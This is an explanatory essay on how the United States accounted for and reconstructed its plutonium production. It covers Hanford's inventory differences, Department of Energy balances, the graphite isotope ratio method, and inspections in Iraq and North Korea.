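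Taking more samples reduces only part of the measurement error. McSween and colleagues explain that random errors tend to average out over many measurements, so they shrink as a percentage of the total. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, stay the same percentage however often staff repeat the measurement. The researchers expected systematic errors to be the main limit at future plants.

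A theft of 8 kg would have been hard to detect at the modelled plant. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a measured shortage above the 54.4 kg limit is about 2% when nothing is missing and about 4% when 8 kg is gone.

More frequent inventories make the error smaller in kilograms, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. McSween and colleagues recommended quarterly inventories for separation plants, but estimated that these would cost the modelled plant $25 million a year in lost production and concluded that this was too expensive to justify changing from the existing six-month interval. A thorough cleanout took two to four weeks, according to GAO, and Savannah River had done six in five years. Advisers to the IAEA estimated that someone with plutonium from a reprocessing plant could put it into a weapon in one to three weeks. A theft just after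 an inventory could therefore go unnoticed until long after the weapon was ready.

A slow, steady theft is a different problem. It is best detected by adding up the differences over many periods, because the loss keeps growing while random errors largely cancel. That works only if the accounts have no steady bias. At PUREX the error in the codes accumulated in the running total, so a theft of a few kilograms a year would have been hidden by the hundreds of kilograms in the accounts that had never existed.

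### Why a balance can't rule out theft

The Department of Energy has argued that measurement explains nearly all of these gaps. *Plutonium Removals* lists seven causes. Three concern plutonium that was held up in equipment, dispersed in waste, or lost in accidental spills that nobody measured. Three concern the difficulty of measurement itself: statistical variation, the many forms that plutonium takes, and a lack of suitable instruments for some materials. The last is mistakes in recording, reporting and rounding. Later recoveries support part of this explanation. Inside Defense reports that the national difference fell from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes after closure work at Hanford and at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado.

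The Department also notes that about 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when reactor codes and instruments were less accurate, and that the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences. Both observations fit the measurement explanation, but neither is strong evidence against theft. Hanford's production peaked in the mid-1960s, so a large share of the difference would have arisen in those years even if accuracy had never improved. A thief at a site with high throughput would also have more plutonium to take and more measurement error to conceal the loss.

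The record at PUREX is better evidence, because it includes a specific fault in the codes, independent measurements that revealed it, and a large fall in the differences once staff stopped using the codes. The fault explains most of the 400 kg, but not every kilogram. If the codes overstated one year's input by roughly 40 kg and the books showed a shortage of 45 kg, nobody could say whether the other 5 kg came from measurement error, residue in a pipe or theft. McSween and colleagues call materials accounting "blind" because it can detect a loss but can't identify the cause.

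The Department accepted the point in 1978, when it wrote that accounting statistics alone could not show with absolute certainty that no theft had occurred. Its conclusion that none had occurred also relied on guards, access controls, investigations of large differences and the absence of any physical sign of an attempt. GAO was more critical. At Savannah River, staff set control ranges from past experience and investigated only differences outside them. Differences of at least 8 kg often fell within the ranges, and the Department then assumed that nobody had diverted any plutonium. GAO concluded that the Department had "no valid basis" for that assumption with the accounting technology available.

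The Department replied that GAO was wrong to apply the record of American weapons plants to commercial plants under international inspection, which would have different safeguards. GAO answered that the limits of the measuring technology would be the same at both.

People outside the Department had little chance to judge for themselves. The Department first published its historical differences in August 1977, and GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) notes that these figures did not match those GAO and Congress had received earlier. The Department relied on physical security to make up for the weak accounts, but that security had problems too. GAO reported deficiencies at Savannah River in 1976 and found many of them uncorrected in the 1980 review.

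## 1993 to 2012: reconstructing total production

The US government first announced how much plutonium Hanford had made on 7 December 1993, almost seven years after the last reactor there shut down. The Department of Energy called the totals preliminary because it didn't have all the documents to support them. In her speech that day, *Openness*, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary (1993) explained that the Department had about 32 million pages to review for release. She also warned that the figures for plutonium in stock might change as clean-up crews found more.

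The production figure soon changed too. Records at the Department's headquarters gave a total for Hanford about 1.5 tonnes above the announced one. The difference is about 2% of the site's lifetime output, or nearly 190 significant quantities. O'Leary had also said that weapons production used about 89 tonnes of plutonium from 1945 to 1988. *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data* (Schwartz, 1996) lists 90.6 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium among the totals the Department later released. If both figures cover the same material, most of the plutonium added to Hanford's total was probably weapons-grade.

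The Department's office in Richland, the town beside the site, asked the contractor then running Hanford for a total that it could defend.

### Two routes to one total

The contractor, Westinghouse Hanford, finished its review in September 1994. Its report, *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors*, describes three steps. Staff first worked out production from the available accountability records. They then calculated it separately from the heat the reactors had released, using conversion factors for the various kinds of fuel. Finally, they set out to resolve any differences between the two results.

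The second step needed several conversion factors because the amount of plutonium produced per unit of heat varies. *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*, by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2011), uses about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day for weapons-grade plutonium and 0.7 for fuel-grade, which is irradiated longer and so loses more plutonium to fission. A reactor that ran at 2,000 megawatts for 300 days would release 600,000 megawatt-days of heat. That corresponds to 540 kg of weapons-grade plutonium or 420 kg of fuel-grade, so a reviewer who assumed the wrong grade would be off by 120 kg.

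The two routes agreed well enough for Westinghouse Hanford to recommend the headquarters records as the most defensible account. The recommended total was the higher figure, 67.4 tonnes of plutonium, of which 12.9 tonnes were not weapons-grade. Hanford also produced 10.6 kg of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in bombs.

The heat calculation's contribution to that choice is less clear. The announced total and the headquarters total differed by only about 2%, so staff would have needed conversion factors accurate to better than 2% to choose between them on heat alone. Savannah River's equations had at times been wrong by several per cent. The calculation could have helped more if the missing 1.5 tonnes came from a few particular years or reactors, because the gap would then have been a much larger share of the production being checked. Otherwise, it could confirm only that the headquarters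 records were approximately right.

The two routes were also not fully independent. Hanford's staff had recorded both the heat and the plutonium, and had revised their production codes in 1961 and 1965 to fit measurements at PUREX. Any conversion factor with that history partly reflects the chemical measurements.

The division into grades is less firm than the total. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Facilities*, a chapter of its 1996 plutonium history, weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7% plutonium-240 and fuel-grade contains 7% to just under 19%. But fuel from one reactor run can contain both, because irradiation is uneven along a tube. In 1983 and 1984 Hanford used special instruments to pick out the lightly irradiated pieces from N Reactor's fuel-grade campaigns. According to *Plutonium Acquisitions*, this sorting moved about 425 kg from the fuel-grade stock to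 the weapons-grade stock.

The total also includes plutonium in irradiated N Reactor fuel that was never dissolved, so no chemist has measured it in solution. According to von Hippel, this unrecovered plutonium accounts for about 4 of the 12.9 tonnes. Gephart's figure of about 67 tonnes recovered therefore appears to be a figure for production. The Department reported an average of 1.9 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium in this fuel, while von Hippel's own calculation for N Reactor fuel uses 1.44 grams. For the 2,100 tonnes of undissolved fuel, the first value gives 4.0 tonnes of plutonium and the second gives 3.0. Longer irradiation could explain the higher value, but von Hippel notes the mismatch without explaining it.

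### The balance published in 1996

The Department published its history of American plutonium in February 1996. Almost all the figures came from the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, the government's official database of nuclear material. Where the database had gaps, the compilers used old reports and memoranda. A paper by staff of the Department and the contractor SAIC, *United States plutonium production, acquisition, and utilization from 1944 through 1994*, also lists library research and interviews as sources, and recommends more complete and consistent record keeping.

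The early records were the weakest. In its history, the U.S. Department of Energy explains that its sites typically generated hundreds of thousands of plutonium transactions a year, and that many of these records survive only in summary, particularly those from before 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission first automated its accounts. Because 68% of the 2.8-tonne national inventory difference dates from before the late 1960s, an auditor investigating most of it may find a yearly total but not the entries behind it.

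The notes to the U.S. Department of Energy's tables also describe adjustments to earlier years' production, which reflect the difference between the plutonium that staff had calculated was in the fuel and the plutonium that the separation plants measured. The correction was sensible, given how the codes had affected the books at PUREX, but it removes evidence of past discrepancies. If a site reports 1,000 kg of production, recovers 970 kg and then lowers its production figure to 970 kg, the books balance and the 30 kg discrepancy no longer appears in them. The national inventory difference therefore understates how much calculation and measurement differed over the years.

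### From 1994 to 2009

In 2012 the Department of Energy brought the balance up to September 2009. The two versions compare as follows, in tonnes:

| | To September 1994 | To September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in production reactors | 103.4 | 103.4 |
| Other receipts | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| **Total receipts** | **111.4** | **111.7** |
| Used in war and in tests | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Discarded to waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
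| Fission, decay and transfers out | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **Total removals** | **9.2** | **14.0** |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Inventory difference | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| **Stock** | **99.5** | **95.4** |

Both columns must add up because the Department calculates the inventory difference by subtraction. A reader therefore learns nothing from the fact that they do, but can learn something from the size of the inventory difference and from what happens to it later.

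The 1996 history gave removals as 12.0 tonnes, not 9.2, because the Department then counted the inventory difference as a removal. The 2012 version seems to contain an error. *Plutonium Removals* recorded 0.7 tonnes sent to foreign countries and 0.1 tonnes to American industry, but the 2012 table swaps these figures for the same period. The total is unaffected, but this appears to be a small example of the recording errors that the Department lists among the causes of inventory differences.

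Between the two dates, receipts rose by 0.3 tonnes, removals rose by 4.8 and the inventory difference fell by 0.4, which accounts for the 4.1-tonne drop in the stock. Most of the fall in the inventory difference came from closing Rocky Flats, where workers recovered about 0.3 tonnes, and the rest came from Hanford. Hanford's inventory difference fell by 132 kg to 1,134 kg, or nearly half of the national figure. PUREX's shortage of more than 400 kg would be about a third of Hanford's inventory difference if the Department counted both in the same way.

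In its 2012 update, the Department revised its figures for waste and the stock but left the production figure unchanged at 103.4 tonnes.

### Why the waste more than doubled

The Department's estimate of the plutonium in its waste rose from 3.9 tonnes in 1994 to 9.7 in 2009. Most of the increase came from processing residues that sites had kept in the hope of recovering the plutonium in them. After the Cold War the plutonium was no longer needed, so the Department reclassified the residues as waste. The sites discarded 4.4 tonnes of plutonium this way, including 3.4 tonnes from Rocky Flats. By 2009, about half of all the waste plutonium was at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico that opened in 1999.

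The other 1.4 tonnes matter more for the reconstruction, because nearly all of this plutonium was already in the waste but the Department had underestimated it or left it out. Rocky Flats waste from before 1970 accounts for 0.8 tonnes, Hanford's waste tanks for 0.4, a commercial disposal site at Hanford for 0.1 and other sites for the remaining 0.1.

Rocky Flats had recorded 333 kg of plutonium in the waste it shipped to Idaho for burial from 1954 to 1970, but instruments of the time were poor at measuring plutonium inside waste containers. Staff from Rocky Flats and Idaho later put the amount at 1,101 kg. They raised the figure for 1966 from 32 kg to 153 kg but lowered those for 1967 and 1968, so they had not simply applied the same factor to every year. Their study is dated August 1995, six months before the Department published the old, lower figures in its history.

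The Department expected these 769 kg to explain most of the remaining 0.9-tonne inventory difference at Rocky Flats, but it had not yet moved them in its accounts. The 2012 update therefore counts the same plutonium twice, once in the waste estimate and once in the national inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. Moving it would reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes.

More government plutonium may have left the stock unrecorded. The waste estimate is 9.7 tonnes, but only 7.8 tonnes appear in the balance as discards. If the entire 1.9-tonne gap were such plutonium, it would explain about four-fifths of the inventory difference. That is an upper limit because some of the waste came from private companies. The Department also warns that its waste figures have a wide margin of uncertainty.

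At Hanford the corrections went in both directions:

| Hanford waste | kg |
|---|---|
| Estimate for 1994 | 1,522 |
| Better sampling and modelling of the tanks | +380 |
| Write-offs and operating losses | +390 |
| Commercial disposal site | +143 |
| Other residues | +110 |
| Shipped to New Mexico | −481 |
| Estimate for 2009 | 2,067 |

The entries add up to 3 kg less than the published total. Only 22 kg of the 143 kg at the commercial site came from the government.

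An appendix to the U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 history describes an earlier discrepancy in Hanford's waste figures. Sites began to report plutonium in waste separately in the early 1970s, and most sites' figures confirmed the losses they had already recorded. Hanford's 1974 estimate, however, was 0.4 tonnes above its recorded losses. Either staff had counted some plutonium twice, or the waste contained plutonium that they had written off as an inventory difference. The Department could not tell which from the site's records, so it adopted the higher figure and checked that the waste would still be safe.

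The books at PUREX showed a plutonium shortage mainly because staff had overstated what came in, while the shortage at Rocky Flats arose mainly because staff had understated what went out. Both errors look the same in a material balance, but only overstated input is a reason to lower the production figure.

Some critics think production was higher than the official figure. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, published an estimate by Robert Alvarez, a former adviser at the Department, that the weapons sites had discarded about 12.7 tonnes of plutonium by 2009, about 4 of them at Hanford. If the Department's balance included 12.7 tonnes of waste, the country would have accounted for about 2.5 tonnes more plutonium than it had ever acquired. Alvarez suggests that total production might have been 0.4 to 3 tonnes higher, and blames gaps in the records of the first 25 years.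 He also allows that sites may have reclassified more of their stock as waste, in which case the official production figure could be right. That seems the likelier explanation, because nearly 8 of the 12.7 tonnes were in solid waste bound for New Mexico, only about half of that waste had arrived, and any plutonium still listed as stock would be counted twice.

### Plutonium and heat

Von Hippel's 2011 test repeated the second step of the Westinghouse Hanford review from outside the government. In the mid-1980s the Department published the heat output of its production reactors for 1951 to 1971, and Thomas Cochran and colleagues obtained further figures for a 1987 book on warhead production. Once the Department declared its yearly plutonium production in 1996, anyone could calculate the ratio of declared plutonium to reactor heat.

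Von Hippel divided the running total of plutonium by the running total of heat for the first eight Hanford reactors, from 1944 to 1963. The plutonium entered the accounts some time after the reactors released the heat, so he assumed a delay of six months. This assumption affects the ratio in the early years but hardly at all by the end, when the totals cover two decades. The series stops at 1963 because Hanford began to make fuel-grade plutonium as well in 1964. By 1963 the ratio had settled at about 0.9 tonnes per terawatt-day, or 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, close to the 0.91 that the Manhattan District had used in 1946.

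The physicist Alexander Glaser had calculated that the ratio for these reactors should be 0.87 if they were making plutonium that was 94% plutonium-239. Von Hippel calls the two values reasonably close, which is fair.

A 3% gap is still 1.8 tonnes of plutonium. Hanford made 54.5 tonnes of weapons-grade material, which at 0.9 tonnes per terawatt-day required about 61 terawatt-days of heat. At Glaser's 0.87, the same heat would have produced 52.7 tonnes. The gap is larger than the 1.5 tonnes between the preliminary and final totals, and either total would have passed von Hippel's test. Since "about 0.9" could mean anything from 0.85 to 0.95, the agreement may be better or worse than 3%.

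A large lie would have been harder to hide. If the government had declared only nine-tenths of Hanford's plutonium but published the true heat output, the ratio of plutonium to heat would have been about 0.8, and someone would have had to explain why the reactors appeared so inefficient.

At Savannah River, the ratio was only 0.57, about a third below Glaser's figure, which von Hippel attributes mainly to tritium production. The reactors there made tritium for the whole arsenal, and a neutron used to make tritium can't also make plutonium. To check this explanation, von Hippel calculated how much tritium the plutonium shortfall implied, at one gram for every 72 grams of plutonium not made. The result was about 7.5 kg a year from 1970 to 1984, enough to maintain roughly six grams in each of 23,000 warheads. Modern warheads use a few grams each, so the explanation is plausible.

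It makes sense, however, only to someone who knows about the tritium and roughly how much the arsenal needed. Without that knowledge, a reader could not tell whether a reactor had made a second product or some of its plutonium had been hidden. An inspector of AI chips would have a similar problem if a developer said that a third of the chips' work had gone to serving customers. The complication is small at Hanford, where, by the same exchange rate, making 10.6 kg of tritium reduced plutonium production by about 0.8 tonnes. Von Hippel adds that the site made roughly a tonne of uranium-233, another bomb material whose production takes up neutrons.

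### The uranium balance

Von Hippel also checked the declarations against the government's uranium purchases. The United States bought about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium, which contained about 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235. Some of that was still unused at the end of the Cold War. The rest should match the amount needed to make the country's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is more than 20% uranium-235 and is used in bombs and submarine fuel.

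| Uranium-235 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Bought | 1,800 |
| Left in the production reactors' fuel supply | −55 |
| Left at the enrichment plants | −250 |
| **Available for use** | **1,495** |
| In highly enriched uranium | 750 |
| Used up in making plutonium | 100 |
| In depleted uranium from making highly enriched uranium | 550 |
| In depleted uranium from making reactor fuel | 69 |
| **Accounted for** | **1,469** |

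Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has taken out part of the uranium-235.

The entry for making plutonium shows how von Hippel arrived at such figures. Hanford's 54.5 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium imply about 60 terawatt-days of heat, and its 12.9 tonnes of other plutonium imply about 18. Roughly 8 of these 78 terawatt-days came from plutonium that fissioned inside the fuel, which leaves 70 from uranium-235. Fissioning one tonne releases about one terawatt-day, so the reactors split about 70 tonnes. For every 100 atoms they split, another 18 absorbed a neutron and became uranium-236. Hanford therefore consumed about 80 tonnes of uranium-235. Savannah River consumed about 18 more before 1968, when its fuel was natural or slightly enriched uranium.

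The two sides differ by 26 tonnes, or less than 2%, which von Hippel calls "better than should be expected" given the uncertainties. This is weak evidence about Hanford's production, because highly enriched uranium dominates the sum. Hanford's plutonium production accounts for only about 130 of the 1,469 tonnes, including a share of the depleted uranium. If the site had secretly made 10% more plutonium, or nearly 7 tonnes, the country would have needed about 13 tonnes more uranium-235. The two sides would then have matched more closely, with a gap of 13 tonnes instead of 26.

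The uranium balance is a stronger check on the bomb uranium, which accounts for most of the total. Von Hippel also compared the declared production of highly enriched uranium with the enrichment work the plants had reported. The two matched reasonably well until about 1964, when the plants began to make large amounts of fuel for civilian power stations.

### Government figures on both sides

All of these tests compare the government's figures with one another, because the figures for heat, uranium purchases and plutonium all came from the Department and its predecessors. The only important number from another source is Glaser's 0.87, which is the value expected for this type of reactor rather than a record of how Hanford's reactors performed.

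The comparison is somewhat more convincing because the Department had released the heat data about a decade before it declared the plutonium, so the compilers of the 1996 history couldn't alter the heat to suit their totals. They could in principle have chosen plutonium figures to suit the heat. There is no sign that they did, and a government trying to mislead would have had little reason to publish an embarrassing 2.8 tonnes of missing plutonium alongside its totals. But readers have to rely on that judgement about motive, because the arithmetic would have come out the same either way. The ratio would also have been the same if a production reactor had been left out of both sets of figures.

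In December 1997, the U.S. Department of Energy put more than 270,000 pages from its Richland office online, according to its *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997). Nearly 40% of the documents concerned reactor operations, and about 20% concerned the production of nuclear material. Officials had kept many of them secret because a reader could have used them to estimate Hanford's output, but that reason no longer applied once the total was public. For three years, the public had known the total without having most of the records behind it. The new pages made a much closer, reactor-by-reactor check possible, but they were still Hanford's own records. A reviewer who wanted a different kind of evidence would have to measure the reactors themselves, starting with their graphite.

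## 1991 to 2024: testing declarations against outside evidence

A government that audits itself may be able to rely on its own figures, as Hanford's reviewers mostly did, but a foreign inspector must allow for the possibility that the operator falsified the records. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) considered what such an inspector could do.

The inspector would begin with the reactor's operating history, which covers its fuel, its power level, and the flow and temperature of its coolant. A reactor that made more plutonium than the government declared would also have used more uranium and released more heat, so the records of the mines, the fuel factory and the cooling system would have to be wrong too. A consistent false history is therefore hard to write, but Fetter thought that people who knew the plants intimately could do it. Experts can often date old records from the paper and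 ink. In 1993, however, most of the countries under suspicion had fairly recent nuclear programmes and probably kept their records in computer files, which someone could alter without detection.

Records can also be genuine and still wrong, like the input figures used at PUREX, which came from Hanford's reactor codes. Fetter expected most governments to make honest declarations, but a skilful forger's records would be as consistent as an honest government's, and a suspicious reader could not tell them apart. Inspecting the reactor's design would not help much either, because operators can run the same reactor in many ways. Fetter wanted physical evidence of how they had run it. The search for such evidence became known as nuclear archaeology, a term that the Federation of American Scientists had used in a 1991 report.

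### A trace in the graphite

Hanford's reactors contained graphite blocks, which slowed neutrons so that uranium absorbed them more easily. The graphite stayed in place when operators replaced the fuel. A small share of the neutrons struck impurities in the graphite and turned some of their atoms into different isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in weight. The longer the reactor ran, and the higher its power, the more atoms changed. The graphite therefore holds a trace of its total neutron exposure, called the fluence. Nobody has shown that an AI chip keeps a comparable trace of its past calculations.

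Fetter proposed measuring radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in a reactor's graphite or steel parts. A suitable isotope had to last for more than a century, so that little of it would have decayed, and could not also occur in nature or come from the fission of the fuel. Of 67 long-lived artificial isotopes, ten met all of Fetter's conditions. Laboratories could measure them to within a few per cent, but the inspector's incomplete knowledge of the reactor would probably limit the accuracy of the plutonium estimate to about 10%.

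Scientists at a government laboratory in Richland, beside Hanford, developed a related technique, the graphite isotope ratio method. They measured the proportions of different isotopes within an impurity, because the original proportions are known. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the calcium in various grades of Hanford graphite ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million, so an inspector could not know how much a particular block had originally contained. But natural calcium has practically the same mix of isotopes everywhere.

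For an isotope that neutrons use up, the basic relation is:

**share of the isotope left = e^(−σΦ)**

Here Φ is the fluence and σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, which physicists know from separate experiments. σΦ is about 0.05 if 95% of the isotope is left and about 0.11 if 90% is left, so graphite with 90% left has received roughly twice as many neutrons as graphite with 95% left. Staff then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate, from the fluence at several points, how much plutonium the reactor has made in total.

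Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004) notes that the method works without a detailed operating history, although having one reduces the error. Wood and colleagues put the standard error for a reactor's lifetime production at about 7% when very little is known about how it had run, so the true figure would lie within 7% of the estimate about two times in three. With realistic information, the standard error would be about 2.6%. An inspector would still want the operator's records, but would depend on them much less than Westinghouse Hanford's reviewers did in 1994.

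### How well the graphite method has worked

The table combines a timeline from *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) with results from separate reports on the tests.

| Date | Reactor | Test | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | C Reactor at Hanford and G-2 in France | Laboratory measurements of irradiated graphite | Precision from a few tenths of a per cent to just over 1% |
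| 1995–1997 | Trawsfynydd 2, a power reactor in Wales | Blind estimate of lifetime plutonium production | 3.63 tonnes, within 0.3% of the declared figure |
| 2000 | BEPO, an early British reactor | Trial with lightly irradiated graphite | Proof of principle |
| 2004–2006 | Research reactors in Michigan and Tbilisi | Trials on other types of reactor | Proof of principle |
| 2022 | Trawsfynydd 1 | Joint American and British exercise | 48 samples collected |

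Trawsfynydd 2 is the only full-scale demonstration on the list and the best evidence for the method. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* explains that staff made the estimate without knowing how much plutonium the operator, Nuclear Electric, had declared. The two figures differed by only about 11 kg.

The laboratory was probably somewhat lucky to get so close. It put its standard error at 5.2%, or nearly 190 kg, and an estimate with that error would land within 0.3% of the right answer only about one time in twenty. Wood and colleagues also mention in a note that they needed special statistical techniques to correct a bias, because the graphite contained so little titanium, the impurity they mainly relied on. Nuclear Electric had supplied the reactor's design and operating history, and had no reason to mislead them. The test therefore shows that the method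 works when the operator cooperates, but not how well it would work if the operator supplied false information.

By 2014 the laboratory's researchers estimated that the standard error was below 2% for graphite reactors whose design and operation are well understood. The 2022 exercise could eventually provide another full-scale test. Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor*, report that half of the samples were for an American estimate of the reactor's total energy production and half were for British engineers planning to dismantle the reactor. They describe the five-week campaign as successful but don't give the energy estimate.

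The published work at Hanford itself does not extend to a production figure. *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* (Wood, Gerlach and colleagues, 2001) reported that repeated measurements of the graphite differed by less than 0.5%, which showed that a laboratory could measure such small traces reliably. It did not estimate how much plutonium C Reactor had made. Later studies concluded that sampling a closed Hanford reactor was feasible but would have cost nearly $1 million in 1995, compared with $146,000 at Trawsfynydd.

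A full survey of the graphite in Hanford's nine production reactors might have been worth the money, because the preliminary and final plutonium totals for the site differed by 1.5 tonnes. Suppose inspectors had estimated each reactor's output with a standard error of 2%, and the reactors had made equal amounts. If the nine errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard error of the site's total would be about 0.7%, or 450 kg. That would have been small enough to show clearly which total was right. If all nine estimates were wrong in the same direction, because of a fault in the shared computer model for example, the standard error would be 2%, or about 1.3 tonnes, and the survey would have given only weak evidence for either total.

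Even a perfect measurement of the graphite would not show how much plutonium and how much tritium a reactor had made, because neutrons leave the same trace in either case. Fetter concluded that an inspector could check only whether the declared amounts of both fitted the fluence. The measurement also would not show what happened to the plutonium after it left the reactor. Wood and colleagues put the uncertainty from losses in separation at 1% to 2% of production, and saw little point in making the reactor estimate much more accurate than that.

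The method is best at testing whether a declaration about a known reactor is correct. It can also reveal whether the operator left some of that reactor's fuel out of the accounts, because the graphite was exposed to neutrons from all of the fuel. An undeclared second reactor would leave no trace in the first reactor's graphite.

### Two instruments in one reactor

Inspectors cannot always get samples, and may not be able to afford them. In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) tested how much they could establish from records alone. They used the archive of JEEP II, a small research reactor near Oslo that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators recorded every startup and shutdown by hand. Until digital recorders replaced them, automatic recorders also plotted instrument readings on rolls of paper, using up to about a kilometre a year.

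The researchers picked a week in early 2010 for which some readings were on paper and others in digital files, and compared the two. The digital files recorded the electric current from ionisation chambers around the reactor, which rose and fell with the rate of fission. The paper records contained thermometer readings that showed how much the water warmed as it passed through the core. On 6 February, both sets of readings showed that the reactor shut down six times and otherwise ran at its full two megawatts. Over the whole week, it ran for the equivalent of 4.68 days at full power, or 9.36 megawatt-days.

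This resembles the check that Hanford's operators could make in 1944 by comparing power readings with the warming of the cooling water. It is useful to an inspector because the instruments work on different physical principles and recorded their readings in different places, so a change to one record would make it conflict with the other. Reistad and colleagues call the resulting information "difficult-to-spoof". That seems reasonable, but they did not test it. Nobody suspected the records of being false, and they examined only one of about 2,700 weeks in the reactor's life.

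They also had a long-serving staff member to explain entries they would otherwise have struggled to interpret. An inspector might lack such help. About 75 of the paper rolls survived, on shelves labelled with an instruction to discard them after five years. Such gaps are common even where nobody has anything to hide. British officials reported that many records from the early years of their country's weapons programme no longer existed, so an inspector can't treat a missing file as proof of deceit.

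The researchers published the digital file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. A match shows that the file is the one they read in July 2021, but not that it was accurate when the recorder made it. For doubtful paper records, specialists can analyse the ink or look for the impressions that writing leaves on the sheets below. If serious doubts remained, Reistad and colleagues expected inspectors to go back to measuring the reactor.

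They chose JEEP II partly because its design, fuel and operating routines had stayed the same throughout its life. Hanford's reactors changed much more, but a similar exercise may be possible there too. Operating records reportedly still exist for many, perhaps all, American plutonium reactors.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Methods like these start from a reactor that the inspector knows about, but Iraq's weapons programme was hidden from inspectors. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The agency regularly inspected the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in places the agency did not inspect, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency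 discovered the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Time's *Bomb Brigades* later described this as the agency's failure to spot the programme.

In terms of accounting, the inspections had worked. But the inspectors had been testing correctness, and the question that mattered was completeness.

The main reform that followed was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a country can sign with the IAEA, which approved the model text in 1997. A country that adopts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which a laboratory can test for tiny traces of nuclear work.

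According to Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, the IAEA can in practice conclude that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use only where the protocol is in force. It must first resolve every inconsistency it has found, using everything it knows about the country. The conclusion is therefore a judgement about a body of evidence, whereas the material balance is a calculation. The judgement also has a gap, because no rule obliges a country to give details of its past activities.

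### Evidence from the air

During the Cold War, Western analysts could not see the Soviet Union's plutonium records or reactors, but they could measure krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms during fission and stays inside the fuel until a separation plant dissolves it. The plants of the time released the gas into the air, where it spread around the world and decayed with a half-life of 10.8 years. Analysts estimated how much was in the atmosphere, subtracted what known plants elsewhere had contributed, and attributed the rest to Soviet plants. From that remainder they could roughly estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated. Von Hippel and two colleagues discussed the approach in *Scientific American* in 1985. The method was attractive because it tested completeness, since a secret separation plant would have added to the krypton just as a declared one did. But subtraction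 magnifies errors. If the atmosphere holds 100 units of krypton and analysts attribute 60 to known plants, 40 remain. If the known plants actually contributed 66, the true remainder is 34, so a 10% change in one figure has made the Soviet estimate 18% too high. Analysts also can't tell from the gas which plant released it, and enriching uranium, as Iraq was trying to do, releases none.

Russia became more open after the Cold War, but the Soviet plutonium total remained uncertain. Wood and colleagues recount that the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov estimated the country's weapons plutonium at 125 tonnes at one conference in 1995 and at 150 tonnes at another a few weeks later, before returning to the lower figure. The 25-tonne difference was more weapons-grade plutonium than Britain, France and Israel held combined. Such estimates depended on assumptions about when each reactor had run and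 at what power. In May 2001, staff from seven Russian institutes met the American researchers to discuss the graphite method. It would have suited Russia well because all of its weapons plutonium came from graphite reactors. The Russians called the method elegant, but the production total was still a state secret. The best estimate the American researchers quoted in 2014, also Diakov's, was 128 tonnes, give or take 8.

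### North Korea's waste

North Korea is the best-known case in which a physical measurement contradicted a declaration. Its safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May the country gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. Inspections began that month, which the IAEA says were meant to verify that the report was correct and to determine whether it was complete.

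North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods taken from its reactor at Yongbyon. Göttsche gives the amount as 84 grams, about a hundredth of a significant quantity. North Korea presented this plutonium to the inspectors, along with waste it said came from the same operation.

The traces of plutonium left in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes as the product, because the chemistry doesn't separate isotopes. The inspectors found that plutonium-240, whose share grows with time in the reactor, made up 2.4% of the product but only about 2.25% of the plutonium in the waste. The difference was small, but it meant that the waste could not have come solely from the fuel that yielded the declared plutonium, so North Korea must have separated plutonium from other fuel as well.

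The samples thus disproved a particular statement and thereby showed that the declaration was incomplete. Few tests of correctness do both. This one worked because, if the declaration was true, the two materials came from a process that mixed nothing else in. But inspectors can't work out from a ratio how much material is missing. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, from the Yongbyon reactor, a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both, and it could never reconstruct the full history.

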